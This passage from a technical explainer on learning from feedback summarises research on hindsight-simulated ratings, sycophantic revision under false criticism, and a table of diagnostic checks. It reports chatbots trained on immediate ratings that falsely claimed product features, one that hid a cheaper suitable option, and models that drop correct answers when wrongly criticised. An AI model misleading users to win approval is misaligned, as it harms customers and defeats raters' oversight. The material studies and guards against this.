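These comparisons all depend on the feedback being right, and relabelling can't correct feedback from a rater who is mistaken or flattered. Suppose a shop's chatbot describes a television truthfully half the time and exaggerates the other half. Customers praise 50% of the truthful descriptions and 90% of the exaggerated ones. Asking the trained model for a description that earns praise would then raise the share of exaggerations from 50% to 64%, according to the formula for the conditioned model. If customers rated the chatbot after the television arrived, they might praise only 10% of the exaggerations and still half of the truthful descriptions, and the share would fall to 17%.

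Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested a way to get the later kind of rating without waiting for a delivery. In their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, raters see a simulated outcome before they judge. The tests covered online shopping, restaurant recommendations and course advice. In the shopping test, a simulated customer has one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution, and wants the cheapest product that meets it. The chatbot knows the features of three products, and the customer has to ask about them.

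1. The customer talks to the chatbot and buys one of the products or nothing.
2. A language model acting as a "world model" predicts the outcome, such as whether the television really has 8K resolution.
3. The customer compares two such experiences and chooses the better one.
4. DPO or PPO trains the chatbot on these choices.

Ordinary RLHF leaves out the second step, so the customer judges the conversation by what they expect to happen. In simplified notation, where U(s) is the value of an outcome s, the two kinds of rating estimate

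E[U(s)] with s drawn from the customer's beliefs, and E[U(s)] with s drawn from the world model.

The chatbot can raise the first rating by changing what the customer believes, but not the second, because the world model's input doesn't include the conversation. An inaccurate world model makes the ratings less accurate, but the chatbot still can't raise them by influencing the model's predictions.

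Liang and colleagues measured the true result separately. Buying nothing scores 0 and buying a product that fails the requirement scores −1. Otherwise, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. If two televisions have 8K resolution and cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the more expensive one scores 0.77.

They trained Llama-2-7B on 10,000 comparisons, with Llama-3.1-70B as the customer and usually also the world model. Satisfaction in this table runs from −1 to 1.

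| Training | Satisfaction | True result |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, immediate ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, ratings after a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO, immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, ratings after a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| The same, with the chatbot's own model as world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

With immediate ratings, satisfaction was almost perfect, but customers would have been better off buying nothing. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. The last row suggests that even a fairly weak world model removes most of the problem.

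A study with 200 people supports this. They shopped with help from a Llama-3-8B model trained with DPO on one of the two kinds of rating, and gave scores from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| | Rating before | Rating after | True result | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

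The ratings before the outcome were practically the same, so a developer who collected only those would not have noticed that one chatbot was misleading its customers. For the first chatbot, these early ratings did not correlate significantly with the true result.

But the simulation has to reveal enough to expose a misleading answer. In one of Liang and colleagues' failure cases, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Dishwashers at $950 and $770 both had them, but the chatbot trained on simulated outcomes said that only the $950 one did. The customer learned that the dishwasher they bought had adjustable racks, so they had no reason to complain. Revealing the facts about all three products would have exposed the omission. Shopping outcomes are also simple to simulate. The results of career advice would be much harder to predict, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a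 single query may not be enough for situations with many stages.

For Liang and colleagues, "hindsight" means changing what the rater knows when judging an output, whereas in hindsight relabelling it means changing the request or description that goes with the output. They then use ordinary preference training, with no label in the model's input. A trainer could combine the two by writing labels, such as "polite, but the buyer got the wrong television", only after simulating the outcome.

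Occasional wrong ratings are a smaller problem than flattery, and some training losses limit their effect. KTO reduces the influence of an example when the model's probability for it has moved far from the reference model's in either direction. An answer that a rater wrongly marked "good" therefore has little effect if training has already made it much less likely. SFT gives improbable outputs more influence because their loss is larger. But KTO may also ignore correct examples that are hard to learn, and it doesn't protect against pleasing exaggerations that the model learns easily.

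### Models that accept wrong criticism

A model can also get bad feedback after training, when a user objects to a correct answer. Models taught to revise their work are the most vulnerable to this. In *Critique-RL* (2025), one model writes critiques and another, trained to follow them faithfully, revises its answers. When the researchers rewarded the critic for getting wrong answers corrected, its suggestions became more aggressive, and the risk of turning correct answers into wrong ones increased.

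The overall effect depends on how many answers were right to begin with. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 problems right and a critic objects to every answer. If the model spoils 20% of its correct answers and fixes 30% of its wrong ones, it loses 14 correct answers and gains 9. Its accuracy falls to 65%, even though it fixed a larger share of its wrong answers than it spoiled of its correct ones. A test should therefore count spoiled and fixed answers separately.

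The problem can appear without training on criticism. Aneesh and colleagues sent Resonance-8B a message criticizing each of its answers, whether right or wrong. They compared its accuracy after the criticism with its accuracy after a neutral request to review the answer, which separates the effect of criticism from the effect of answering twice.

| Second message | After teacher's explanations | After filtered fine-tuning | After DPO |
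|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral request to review (accuracy) | 28.0% | 38.3% | 41.1% |
| "There may be an issue" (change in points) | −0.3 | −0.7 | −2.1 |
| The answer is wrong | −3.7 | −4.1 | −9.2 |
| An evaluator marked the answer wrong | −3.2 | −3.7 | −8.7 |

After DPO, the model lost 22% of its accuracy when told that it was wrong, compared with 11% before DPO. DPO made the model more accurate but also more likely to abandon a correct answer when challenged, and a test of first answers alone would have missed the second effect. The experiment covers one small model and one subject, and none of its training stages used criticism, so it doesn't show how a model trained on written comments would respond. The same simple test could be used on such a model.

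A feedback-conditional policy needs a slightly different test, because a false complaint in its input can produce the bad answer it describes. Luo and colleagues' test with blaming comments is one example. Tayal and colleagues extend the concern to deliberate attacks, since anyone who controls the feedback can influence an agent that acts on it. They recommend recording where each piece of feedback came from and deciding how far to trust it.

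### Symptoms and checks

These checks cover the problems that are most likely to escape notice in an average score.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The output stays the same when the label changes | The network ignores the label | Compare the log-probability of the same output under the good and bad labels |
| The answer repeats long passages from an earlier one in the prompt | The model learned to copy between similar answers, as Liu and colleagues warn | Remove the earlier answer or swap in an unrelated one, and see whether quality drops |
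| Answers get shorter in every round | The requested praise includes words such as "concise" | Plot length and accuracy together, then repeat the run without those words |
| Scores rise only on easy relabelled goals | The new goals reflect what the model already does | Test on original requests and report each type of task separately |
| Ratings rise while accuracy stays flat | Raters reward confidence or can't see the consequences | Use an answer key, or ask for a second rating once the outcome is known |
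| Correct answers change when a user objects | The model accepts any criticism as true | Criticise correct answers falsely, with a neutral request to review as the control |
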